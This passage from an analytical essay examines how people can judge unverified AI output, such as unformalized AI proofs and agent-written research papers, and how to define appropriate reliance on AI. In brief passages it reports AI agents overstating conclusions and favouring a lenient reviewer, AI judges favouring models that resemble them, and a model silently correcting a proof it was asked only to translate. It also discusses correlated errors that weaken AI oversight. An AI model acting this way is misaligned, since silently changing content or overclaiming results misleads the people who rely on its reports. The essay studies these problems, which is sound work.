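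On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He admitted that he didn't yet fully understand the proof. 72news.ru reports that researchers verified it the following Monday. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the proof's formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. The 72news.ru report may mean only that the code passed the check by Lean, a proof-checking program.

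### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had worked on these questions for months, and they graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

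The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the author called "a huge leap".

Someone who judged this work by the parts that are easy to check would have overrated it. The code ran and the numbers were reproducible, but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

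The agents also had AI reviewers. One review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its review too much weight even though the other tools were far more critical. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but this doesn't show that it had good judgment. Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

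The authors' grades are an imperfect standard because the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review isn't a clear standard either. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Trust in reasons one can't assess

Long before AI, people depended on reasons they couldn't assess. The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be rational. If Rosa has good reason to think a colleague has good reasons for a claim, she can reasonably believe the claim without knowing those reasons or being able to judge them. Hardwig's examples include a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone.

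In Hardwig's cases, the reasons are spread among people who can each assess their own part. An unformalized AI proof may have no such person behind it. Rosa can trust the mathematician who sent her the paper, but he may be relying on OpenAI, whose staff may not have followed the argument either. A Lean proof partly fills this gap, because people understand how the kernel works even if they don't understand the proof.

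In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments and replies to each other, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, their track records, and whether other experts agree with them. An AI model has no credentials in the usual sense, but the other four can substitute for checking its output. People can also ask a model the same question a hundred times, which makes its consistency easier to test than a person's.

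### Track record on checkable results

Goldman's example of a good track record is predicting eclipses. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether an eclipse happens when predicted. Similarly, Rosa could check how often a model has been right on problems people have since settled.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. People can check 400 of them, and 95% of those (380) are right. Overall accuracy then depends on *r*, the share of the other 600 that are right:

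overall accuracy = (380 + 600*r*) ÷ 1,000

| Share of unchecked outputs that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 98% |

With 380 of the 400 checked outputs correct and another 600 unchecked, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. An estimate of 95% assumes that the unchecked outputs are as good as the checked ones. Rechecking the 400 wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the other 600.

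That assumption may not hold for OpenAI's release. The company may have tried to formalize some results and failed because the proofs contained errors, in which case the unformalized results would contain more errors than the formalized ones. Results could also have been left unformalized because they are longer or belong to fields for which Lean has less ready-made material.

A random sample would help. Suppose specialists draw 60 of the 600 unchecked outputs at random, study each one for as long as it takes, and find that 48 (80%) are right. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so overall accuracy is probably between 80% and 92%. But this works only if they reach a verdict on all 60. If they set aside ten that they can't understand, they are again judging only the checkable outputs.

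Past successes also have to resemble the new case to be useful in judging it. An earlier OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI says that outside mathematicians checked the proof. That is evidence that such models can make discoveries, but it is one success by a different model, and the company chose to announce it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its latest model failed to solve. Even then, readers would learn how often the model produces a solution the company considers worth publishing, but not how often those solutions are right.

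### Agreement among judges

If Rosa can't check the proof, she might ask two reviewers. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, both overlook 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between their misses:

share both miss = 0.04 + 0.16 × correlation

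| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

Rosa can't work out how correlated the reviewers' errors are from their individual error rates. Goldman makes the same point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once a novice has heard the guru, a thousand followers who agree with him give her no further evidence that he is right.

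AI reviewers often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for models picking at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

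Those results come mostly from questions with short answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their open-ended research tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all of Claude's failures recurred. This was a single run, but it gives reason to doubt that a second company's model is an independent check.

Agreement among people isn't always independent evidence either. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group hasn't endorsed the findings. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the group has also warned AI companies against picking people for early access to results, partly because a company can use their reputation to gain credibility. Rosa gets better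 evidence from mathematicians who chose for themselves what to examine and worked without seeing each other's verdicts.

### Consistency

Rosa could ask a model to prove the result again, or to judge the same proof several times. If the answers contradicted each other, she would know that at least one was wrong. When Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the manuscripts, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". OpenAI's unreleased model had presented the same result as proved. Lee can infer that one of the two models is wrong, but not which one.

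Consistent answers give her less evidence, because a model that has learned a false lemma will use it every time. The three withdrawn manuscripts agreed with one another because two of them had inherited the same mistake.

A second proof that uses a different method is better evidence, because it may avoid any error in the first. But two proofs that look different can depend on the same false lemma, so Rosa should check what they have in common before she treats them as independent evidence.

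### Cross-examination

Questions can expose a weak argument, as they did in the debate experiments when judges could check quotations. Goldman notes that a novice who can't evaluate an argument can still see whether an expert answers objections. But the novice may mistake a quick, confident reply for a good one, and a chatbot can reply that way to almost any objection.

Cross-examining a model works better if its reply contains something the user can check. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra where the Navier–Stokes paper and its code differed. The model pointed to particular equations and lines of code, which the researchers compared by hand. They used the model only to find the right place, so they didn't need to trust its judgment.

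Moshkovitz used the same model to read the Unique Games paper. The model combined claims from across the paper into a reasonable statement of what one part of the construction achieves. That statement may be what the paper means, or the model may have supplied a more sensible version, much as it replaced the faulty factors with correct ones when asked only to translate a proof. A reader who depends on an AI to explain an AI's proof can end up checking an argument that isn't in the paper.

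### Incentives

OpenAI has an interest in the success of these results. Lee notes that the company plans to list on the stock market and that impressive mathematics could support its valuation. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager also overstated what GPT-5 had done, claiming that it had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the company's researchers then admitted the mistake.

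But a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. It can even make the company careful, because announcing a false proof could embarrass it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which published ten results with Lean proofs in August, accepted responsibility for their correctness. This gives the company a reason to avoid errors that people are likely to find, but much less reason to look for errors that would take years to surface.

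Considering OpenAI's incentives is therefore most useful for deciding what else to ask for. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so Rosa should ask how it chose them. It also convened the physicists who judged the Yang–Mills proof, so she should give more weight to the views of mathematicians it didn't select.

### Scoring judges without an answer key

When nobody knows the right answer, one can still score judges by comparing their reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser propose one such method, peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It pays a judge according to how well her report predicts another judge's.

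Suppose half of all proofs are sound, and each judge's impression is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a proof looks sound to Rosa, the chance that it also looks sound to a second judge is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the result looks flawed to Rosa, the chance that it looks sound to the second judge is 0.32. The scorer converts Rosa's report into the corresponding prediction about the second judge. Her score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the second judge's answer under that prediction.

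| | Second judge says "sound" | Second judge says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa says "sound" | −0.56 | −1.64 |
| Rosa says "flawed" | −1.64 | −0.56 |

If the proof looks sound to Rosa and the second judge is honest, she does better on average by saying it looks sound (−0.90) than by lying (−1.30), even though nobody has checked the proof.

Now suppose Rosa notices a sign error in the proof and knows that the second judge will miss it. She scores −1.64 if she reports the error and −0.56 if she keeps quiet. The judges could also agree to call every proof sound without reading any. Each would then score −0.56 every time, which is better than the −0.90 they average by working honestly.

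Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), deals better with an informed minority. Each judge gives a verdict and also predicts how many others will give each verdict. The main part of the score rewards verdicts that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted:

information score = log₂(share who gave the verdict ÷ average predicted share)

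A second part rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of judges say "flawed", but the average prediction was that 20% would. Each judge who said "flawed" gets log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or 1 point, and each who said "sound" gets log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.4. The minority scores higher because the judges who spotted the error knew that many would miss it, while those who missed it expected little dissent. Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose an answer from a crowd, by picking the one that is more popular than people predicted.

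This still requires that some judges notice the error. If all of them miss it, they all say "sound", and if they had predicted 90% agreement, each earns log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.15 points, for a wrong verdict. Both methods assume that the judges' impressions have nothing in common except the truth about the proof. Judges that are AI models trained on similar text may also share a mistake, and neither method can distinguish agreement about the truth from agreement about the mistake.

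### Can trust still be calibrated?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is for the task at hand. One view is that Rosa can still calibrate her trust without an answer key, because she has other evidence of reliability. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98% or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct. He could cite the Lean check as a reason for his confidence, and he would presumably be less sure of a manuscript that hadn't been formalized. On this view, trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the strength of the evidence.

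The opposing view is that the word "calibrated" no longer applies. People calibrate a thermometer by comparing it with a known temperature, and without one they can adjust the thermometer but not calibrate it. Similarly, the evidence on the thousand outputs is consistent with any accuracy from 38% to 98%, so someone who says "95%" has added an assumption, and no result so far could prove her wrong. Two careful people could make different assumptions and both claim to be calibrated.

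The first view is more convincing for mathematics, where people usually find the answer eventually. Rosa and her colleagues could write down today how likely they think each of 100 unformalized results is to hold, then compare their estimates with what people establish over the next ten years. If the two match, their trust was calibrated, even though nobody could have known it at the time. They would have to choose the results at random and keep track of those that remain unsettled, or the selection problem would return.

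That comparison is impossible for questions that will never be settled, such as some of Nora's questions about leaving her partner. A person can still have better or worse reasons for trusting advice on them. But calling that trust calibrated implies a measurement that nobody can make, and it would be more accurate to state the evidence and the assumptions.

Mathematicians can also use a result without deciding how far to trust it. For decades they have proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and Rosa can do the same with OpenAI's result. If the result turns out to be false, her own proof will still be correct, and her readers will know exactly which conclusions have lost their support. A doctor can't do this with an unchecked treatment recommendation, because she can't treat the patient only on the condition that the recommendation is right.

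## Definitions of appropriate reliance, tested on the cases

The nine cases differ in who could say whether an output is good, and in how long a bad one takes to show.

| Case | What people rely on | Who has a reference answer | What researchers can log | When a bad result would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Draft sentences | Nobody, but the translator has the source text | Keystrokes, time, edits | When someone compares the texts or acts on a mistake |
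| Code completion | Suggested lines | Tests, in part | Acceptances, later edits | At the next test, or much later |
| Coding agents | Whole changes to a program | Tests and reviewers, in part | Commits, approvals, interruptions | In minutes for a broken button, perhaps years for a security hole |
| Patient messages and notes | Draft replies and notes | Nobody for replies, a recording for part of a note | Clicks, edits, time | In days or weeks, if the patient gets worse |
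| Writing with suggestions | Phrases and ideas | Nobody | Accepted text | Possibly never |
| Factual answers | Claims and sources | Reference works | Final answers, opened links | When someone looks it up |
| Personal advice | Recommendations | Nobody | Conversations, what people say they did | In weeks or years, or never |
| Oversight experiments | Advisers' arguments | The researcher | Verdicts, confidence | When the researcher scores the verdict |
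| Unchecked results | Proofs and papers | Nobody yet | Reported errors, withdrawals | In days or decades |

Only the factual questions and the oversight experiments have a complete answer key for their conclusions, and participants in the oversight experiments can't see it. The other cases need a definition of appropriate reliance that doesn't depend on an output being simply correct. The four candidate definitions are based on outcomes, parts, checking and stakeholders.

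### Did the desired outcome follow?

Ibrahim and colleagues define all three terms by what happens afterwards:

- Appropriate reliance means relying on the LLM and achieving the desired outcome.
- Overreliance means relying on it and not achieving the outcome.
- Underreliance means not relying on it and not achieving the outcome, when only relying on it would have achieved it.

They would measure the outcome immediately for factual tasks, but days or weeks later for advice. The definition applies even where no output is correct, so it covers Nora's decision about Oscar and Hannah's reply to Ivan.

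However, it counts bad luck as overreliance. Suppose Hannah checks a drafted reply against Ivan's record and sends it, and he then has a reaction that no doctor could have foreseen. She relied on the draft and the desired outcome didn't follow. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar objection to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. Two people submit identical loan applications and the AI makes the same prediction for both, but one repays the loan and the other defaults. By that standard, a lender who followed the AI both times relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two applications.

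Under the definition, careless reliance also counts as appropriate if it turns out well. A programmer who commits an insecure password function without reading it has relied appropriately if nobody ever attacks the program. Scores based on correct answers have a similar weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the score was the share of decisions in which participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so someone who followed every recommendation without reading it would have scored 75%. Participants' scores rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when they saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of input, but they had become more willing to follow the AI, not better at telling its good advice from its bad.

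Good reliance doesn't guarantee good results either. Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often conflate the two. Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with two people who sort images with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they decide for themselves when it isn't. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so they end up at 82% and 55%, even though they rely on the AI equally well.

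Underreliance is the hardest to detect because nobody sees what would have happened if the person had relied on the AI. If Nora decides without a chatbot and regrets it, she underrelied only if its advice would have led her to a better result. Random assignment can help estimate underreliance across a group. Suppose 60 of 100 people assigned to decide without a chatbot achieve their goal, compared with 70 of 100 assigned to rely on one. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, the chatbot would have helped at least 10 of the 40 who failed without it. It could have helped all 40 if it would also have made 30 of the other 60 fail.

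### Did the person keep the good parts and repair the bad?

A second definition is based on the text rather than the result. A person relies appropriately if she keeps every good part of an output and repairs or drops every bad one. Keeping a bad part is overreliance, and replacing a good part is underreliance. This works well for post-editing, where it distinguishes a translator who fixes errors from one who only swaps synonyms.

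But people have to agree on how to divide an answer into parts. The chatbot's answer about Brazil says in one sentence that Brazil is South America's largest and most populous country. Suppose a reader accepts everything true in the answer except that Brazil is the largest. If the sentence counts as one claim, she rejected 1 of 3 true claims, and if it counts as two, she rejected 1 of 4. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the method of splitting a text changes how well its sources appear to support it. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds that a program may alter a claim while splitting the text. If it turns a false claim into a true one, the text gets a better score than it deserves.

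People also have to agree on which parts are good, and trained annotators often don't. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) measured agreement on translation errors in four language directions and reports Cohen's kappa values from 0.26 to 0.54 for whole segments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) repeated an earlier evaluation under the same error scheme, and the original annotators had marked seven times as many errors per segment as the new ones. The paper attributes this mainly to the choice of annotators. A translator who left those drafts untouched would therefore have kept seven times as many bad parts by the original annotators' standard as by the new annotators' standard.

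A text can have a fault that isn't in any one part of it. The cancer specialists who edited GPT-4's drafts seldom told patients to come in, and a reply can lack that advice even if every sentence in it is sound. Julia's post about social media contains nothing false, but the suggestion may have changed what she wrote about. One could require people to add whatever is missing, but then they would have to agree on what belongs in the text, as the auditors of clinical notes do.

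The definition is also too demanding for a text that someone reads only for the gist.

### Was a check worth its cost?

Fok and Weld propose a "strategy-graded" definition, under which people rely appropriately if they accept the AI's recommendation when they can expect beforehand that it will do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, and her reliance is appropriate even on the rare occasion when it errs. Her expectation can also depend on the situation. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know that it often fails there.

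Liao describes this choice with two formulas:

value of relying = P(AI right) × gain − P(AI wrong) × loss

value of not relying = P(person right) × gain − P(person wrong) × loss

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

difference = (P(AI right) − P(person right)) × (gain + loss)

This is positive whenever the AI is more likely to be right, whatever the stakes. So people who follow high-stakes advice as often as low-stakes advice, as Luettgau's participants did, aren't necessarily making a mistake. But the formulas leave out a third option, checking the output first, and the stakes matter a great deal in deciding whether to check.

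A person should examine a part of an output if:

chance of error × chance of catching it × harm > checking cost

On this definition, a person overrelies if she uses part of an output without checking it when a check would have been worthwhile. She underrelies if she checks or redoes a part when that wasn't worthwhile.

Suppose Carla post-edits a technical manual. Checking a page takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses causes 100 minutes of extra work later. All these numbers are invented.

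| Pages with an error | Work that a check saves on average | Cost of a check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes | 3 minutes | Check |
| 2% | 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 minutes | 3 minutes | Don't check |

She should start checking when the error rate exceeds 3 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 3.75%.

Passing on errors can therefore be appropriate. With an error rate of 2%, a manual of 1,000 pages has about 20 errors. She would spend 3,000 minutes checking it and save only 1,600, so she should leave it unchecked, even though all 20 errors will get through. At 5% she should check every page, but she will still miss 10 of the 50 errors. An auditor can't tell from the number of errors in the finished manual whether she relied on the machine too much.

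*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version of this rule, in which repairs take time and sometimes fail. If Carla's repairs take 10 minutes and work 90% of the time, catching an error saves an average of 0.9 × 100 − 10, or 80 minutes. If 5% of outputs contain errors and she catches 80% of them, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 80, or 3.2 minutes, and is barely worthwhile. If she caught only 70%, it would save 2.8 minutes and she should skip it. So one translator may check while another of similar ability doesn't, and the paper shows mathematically that such jumps in behaviour are a general feature of the problem.

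They also point out that a worker and her employer may weigh the stakes differently. If Carla's employer loses 100 minutes to a missed error but she loses only 20, she may rationally skip checks that the employer would want.

The same reasoning applies to stronger checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) compares the extra effort a stronger check takes with the extra harm it prevents. If a second reader took 2 more minutes a page and raised the share of errors caught from 80% to 95%, she would save only 0.05 × 0.15 × 100 = 0.75 minutes a page, so the second reading wouldn't be worth it.

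Factories have used a similar rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule", which says that under certain conditions it is cheapest to inspect either every incoming part or none. One condition is that a final test will catch any product with a defective part. A program's tests catch some of the defects in its code, but no similar test checks Hannah's reply before it reaches Ivan.

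### Where the error rate comes from

Carla could get an error rate from an independent audit of a random sample of similar drafts. For agents that carry out many steps, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with error rates from benchmark logs and updating them in use. If past audits found errors on 2 of 100 pages and Carla then finds errors on 4 of the next 50, the combined rate is 6 ÷ 150, or 4%, and she should start checking.

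If she stops checking, she finds no errors, so her estimate stays low even if the machine gets worse. She should therefore keep checking a few random pages even when the rule is to skip the rest.

Zhou and colleagues tested a related model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents. People finished tasks 13.54% faster when they checked at points the model chose along the way than when they checked only at the end.

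Surveys show less about whether people check AI output appropriately than about how often they check it. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. Checking only some of the time may be appropriate if people check the outputs where errors are likely or harmful.

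The rule suits George's coding agent, since he can approve requests to list files without reading them and read the requests to delete files. It helps Rosa much less because she can't follow the proof, so her chance of catching an error is close to zero and under the rule she would never check. The rule also doesn't cover whether she should use the result, which depends on how what it saves her compares with the harm she should expect from it. Carla can make this comparison. At the 5% error rate, she spends 3 minutes checking a page and should expect another 0.05 × 0.2 × 100, or 1 minute, of trouble from it, so the machine's draft is worth using if it saves her more than 4 minutes a page. Rosa can't do the same calculation because she doesn't know the error rate.

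Checking can also take almost as much effort as doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool is worth using even with full review for tasks like copying fields from a form, where checking takes much less effort than producing the output, but not for work that depends on judgment, where checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

Finally, the rule works only if people can recognize an error. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent sometimes booked a hotel that was slightly more expensive but had better transport links, and participants found it hard to say whether that was an error. The traveler might be delighted with such a booking even if the employer paying for it was not.

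### Good for whom?

Liao's cover letter example shows how far such disagreements can go. Under a stakeholder-based definition, a person relies appropriately from one party's point of view if the output she uses is good by that party's criteria. Suppose Sara applies for a job with a fluent letter from a chatbot. It describes her experience accurately but claims that she has "long admired" a company she discovered yesterday. She doesn't mention the chatbot.

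| Party | What the party cares about | Verdict on Sara's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Sara | Persuasiveness, coherence | Good |
| The employer | Facts, transparency | Partly false, and silent about the AI |
| Competing applicants | Fairness | Depends on whether they have the same help |

Studies of the freelance platform Freelancer.com suggest who gains and loses from such letters. In April 2023, the platform gave some members a tool that drafts cover letters, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye estimate in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) that access to the tool raised an applicant's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, though this result isn't robust. Most applicants sent the AI's drafts with little or no editing.

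After the tool arrived, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who tailored their own letters lost some of the advantage of doing so. Employers instead gave more weight to reputation scores from past work, which may favor established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they followed the market for only about five months after the launch.

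Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated what would happen on the same platform if letters revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But employers were better off by less than 1%, because they saved more on wages than they lost by hiring less able workers. So the main losers were able applicants, while less able ones gained, which means "competitors" aren't a single party. The simulation assumes that letters become completely useless, which goes further than what Cui and colleagues observed.

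Other cases involve similar conflicts. The writers in Röttger's study often preferred AI versions of their opinions that made them seem more extreme to readers. A student may get a good grade for an essay but learn nothing from it. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* distinguishes patterns of reliance by their consequences for learning, and rejects calibrating reliance to the system's accuracy.

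This definition shows whose interests the other definitions leave out, but it gives no single verdict when the parties disagree. Sometimes their interests coincide. The claim about admiring the company could keep Sara from getting the job if the interviewer asks about it, so she and the employer both have a reason to want it removed. They may still disagree about whether she should mention the chatbot.

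The checking rule is the most useful of the four definitions for someone who has to decide now, because she can apply it without knowing how things will turn out. But it is incomplete until people agree on what counts as an error and whose harm to include. If Hannah counts only the time she would lose to a follow-up message, she will check less than if she counts the danger to Ivan.

### Telling a good draft from a careless reader

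To apply any of these definitions, researchers need to separate the quality of the draft from the care of the person using it, and no single measure does this. In this invented example, four people each edit a different document of the same length, and later take a test with ten planted errors.

| | Text edited | Errors in the draft | Errors left | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good draft, careful reader | 1% | 1 | 0 | 9 of 10 |
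| Good draft, careless reader | 0% | 1 | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| Poor draft, careful reader | 12% | 12 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| Poor draft, careless reader | 1% | 12 | 11 | 2 of 10 |

An edit log alone doesn't distinguish the careful reader of the good draft from the careless reader of the poor one. An independent audit of the errors before and after editing does, but it barely distinguishes the two readers of good drafts, who differ by a single error. Planted errors are needed to show that one of them wasn't paying attention, but they don't measure how good the drafts usually are.

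Researchers can also estimate how much a draft changes the text, the time taken and the result by randomly assigning some people to work without one. They can check later outcomes to see whether the errors that got through did any harm.

| Measure | Cases that allow it | Where it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Edit log with an independent audit | Translation, code, clinical notes with a recording | Opinion writing, which may contain no errors, and replies that need medical judgment |
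| Planted errors | Translation, code, factual answers, simulated patient messages | Real patient records and questions about values |
| Random assignment to no draft or advice | Translation, code, patient messages, writing, factual answers, personal advice, oversight experiments | Proofs that no person could have written instead |
| Delayed outcomes | Code, patient messages, personal advice, unchecked results | Writing, where nobody may ever notice the influence |

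Hospitals could combine all four by randomly assigning some clinicians to write without drafts, auditing a sample of drafts and replies, planting errors in simulated messages, and tracking what happened to the real patients. If clinicians edited drafts less but still caught the planted errors, and errors in the real replies stayed rare, the drafts had probably improved.

For unchecked mathematics, researchers can't yet audit most of the proofs, but they can test reviewers by adding one false step to a proof of a known theorem and seeing who finds it. The results would help Rosa choose a reviewer, though an error in a very long AI proof may be much harder to spot.

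Of the cases, personal advice gives researchers the least room to test whether reliance was appropriate. They can plant a wrong figure in the rent calculation, but they can't plant an error in an answer about whether Nora wants children more than she wants to stay with Oscar. For that question, they can only randomly assign people to receive a chatbot's advice or not, and interview them later. This could show that the advice helps people in Nora's position on average, but not whether she was right to follow it.
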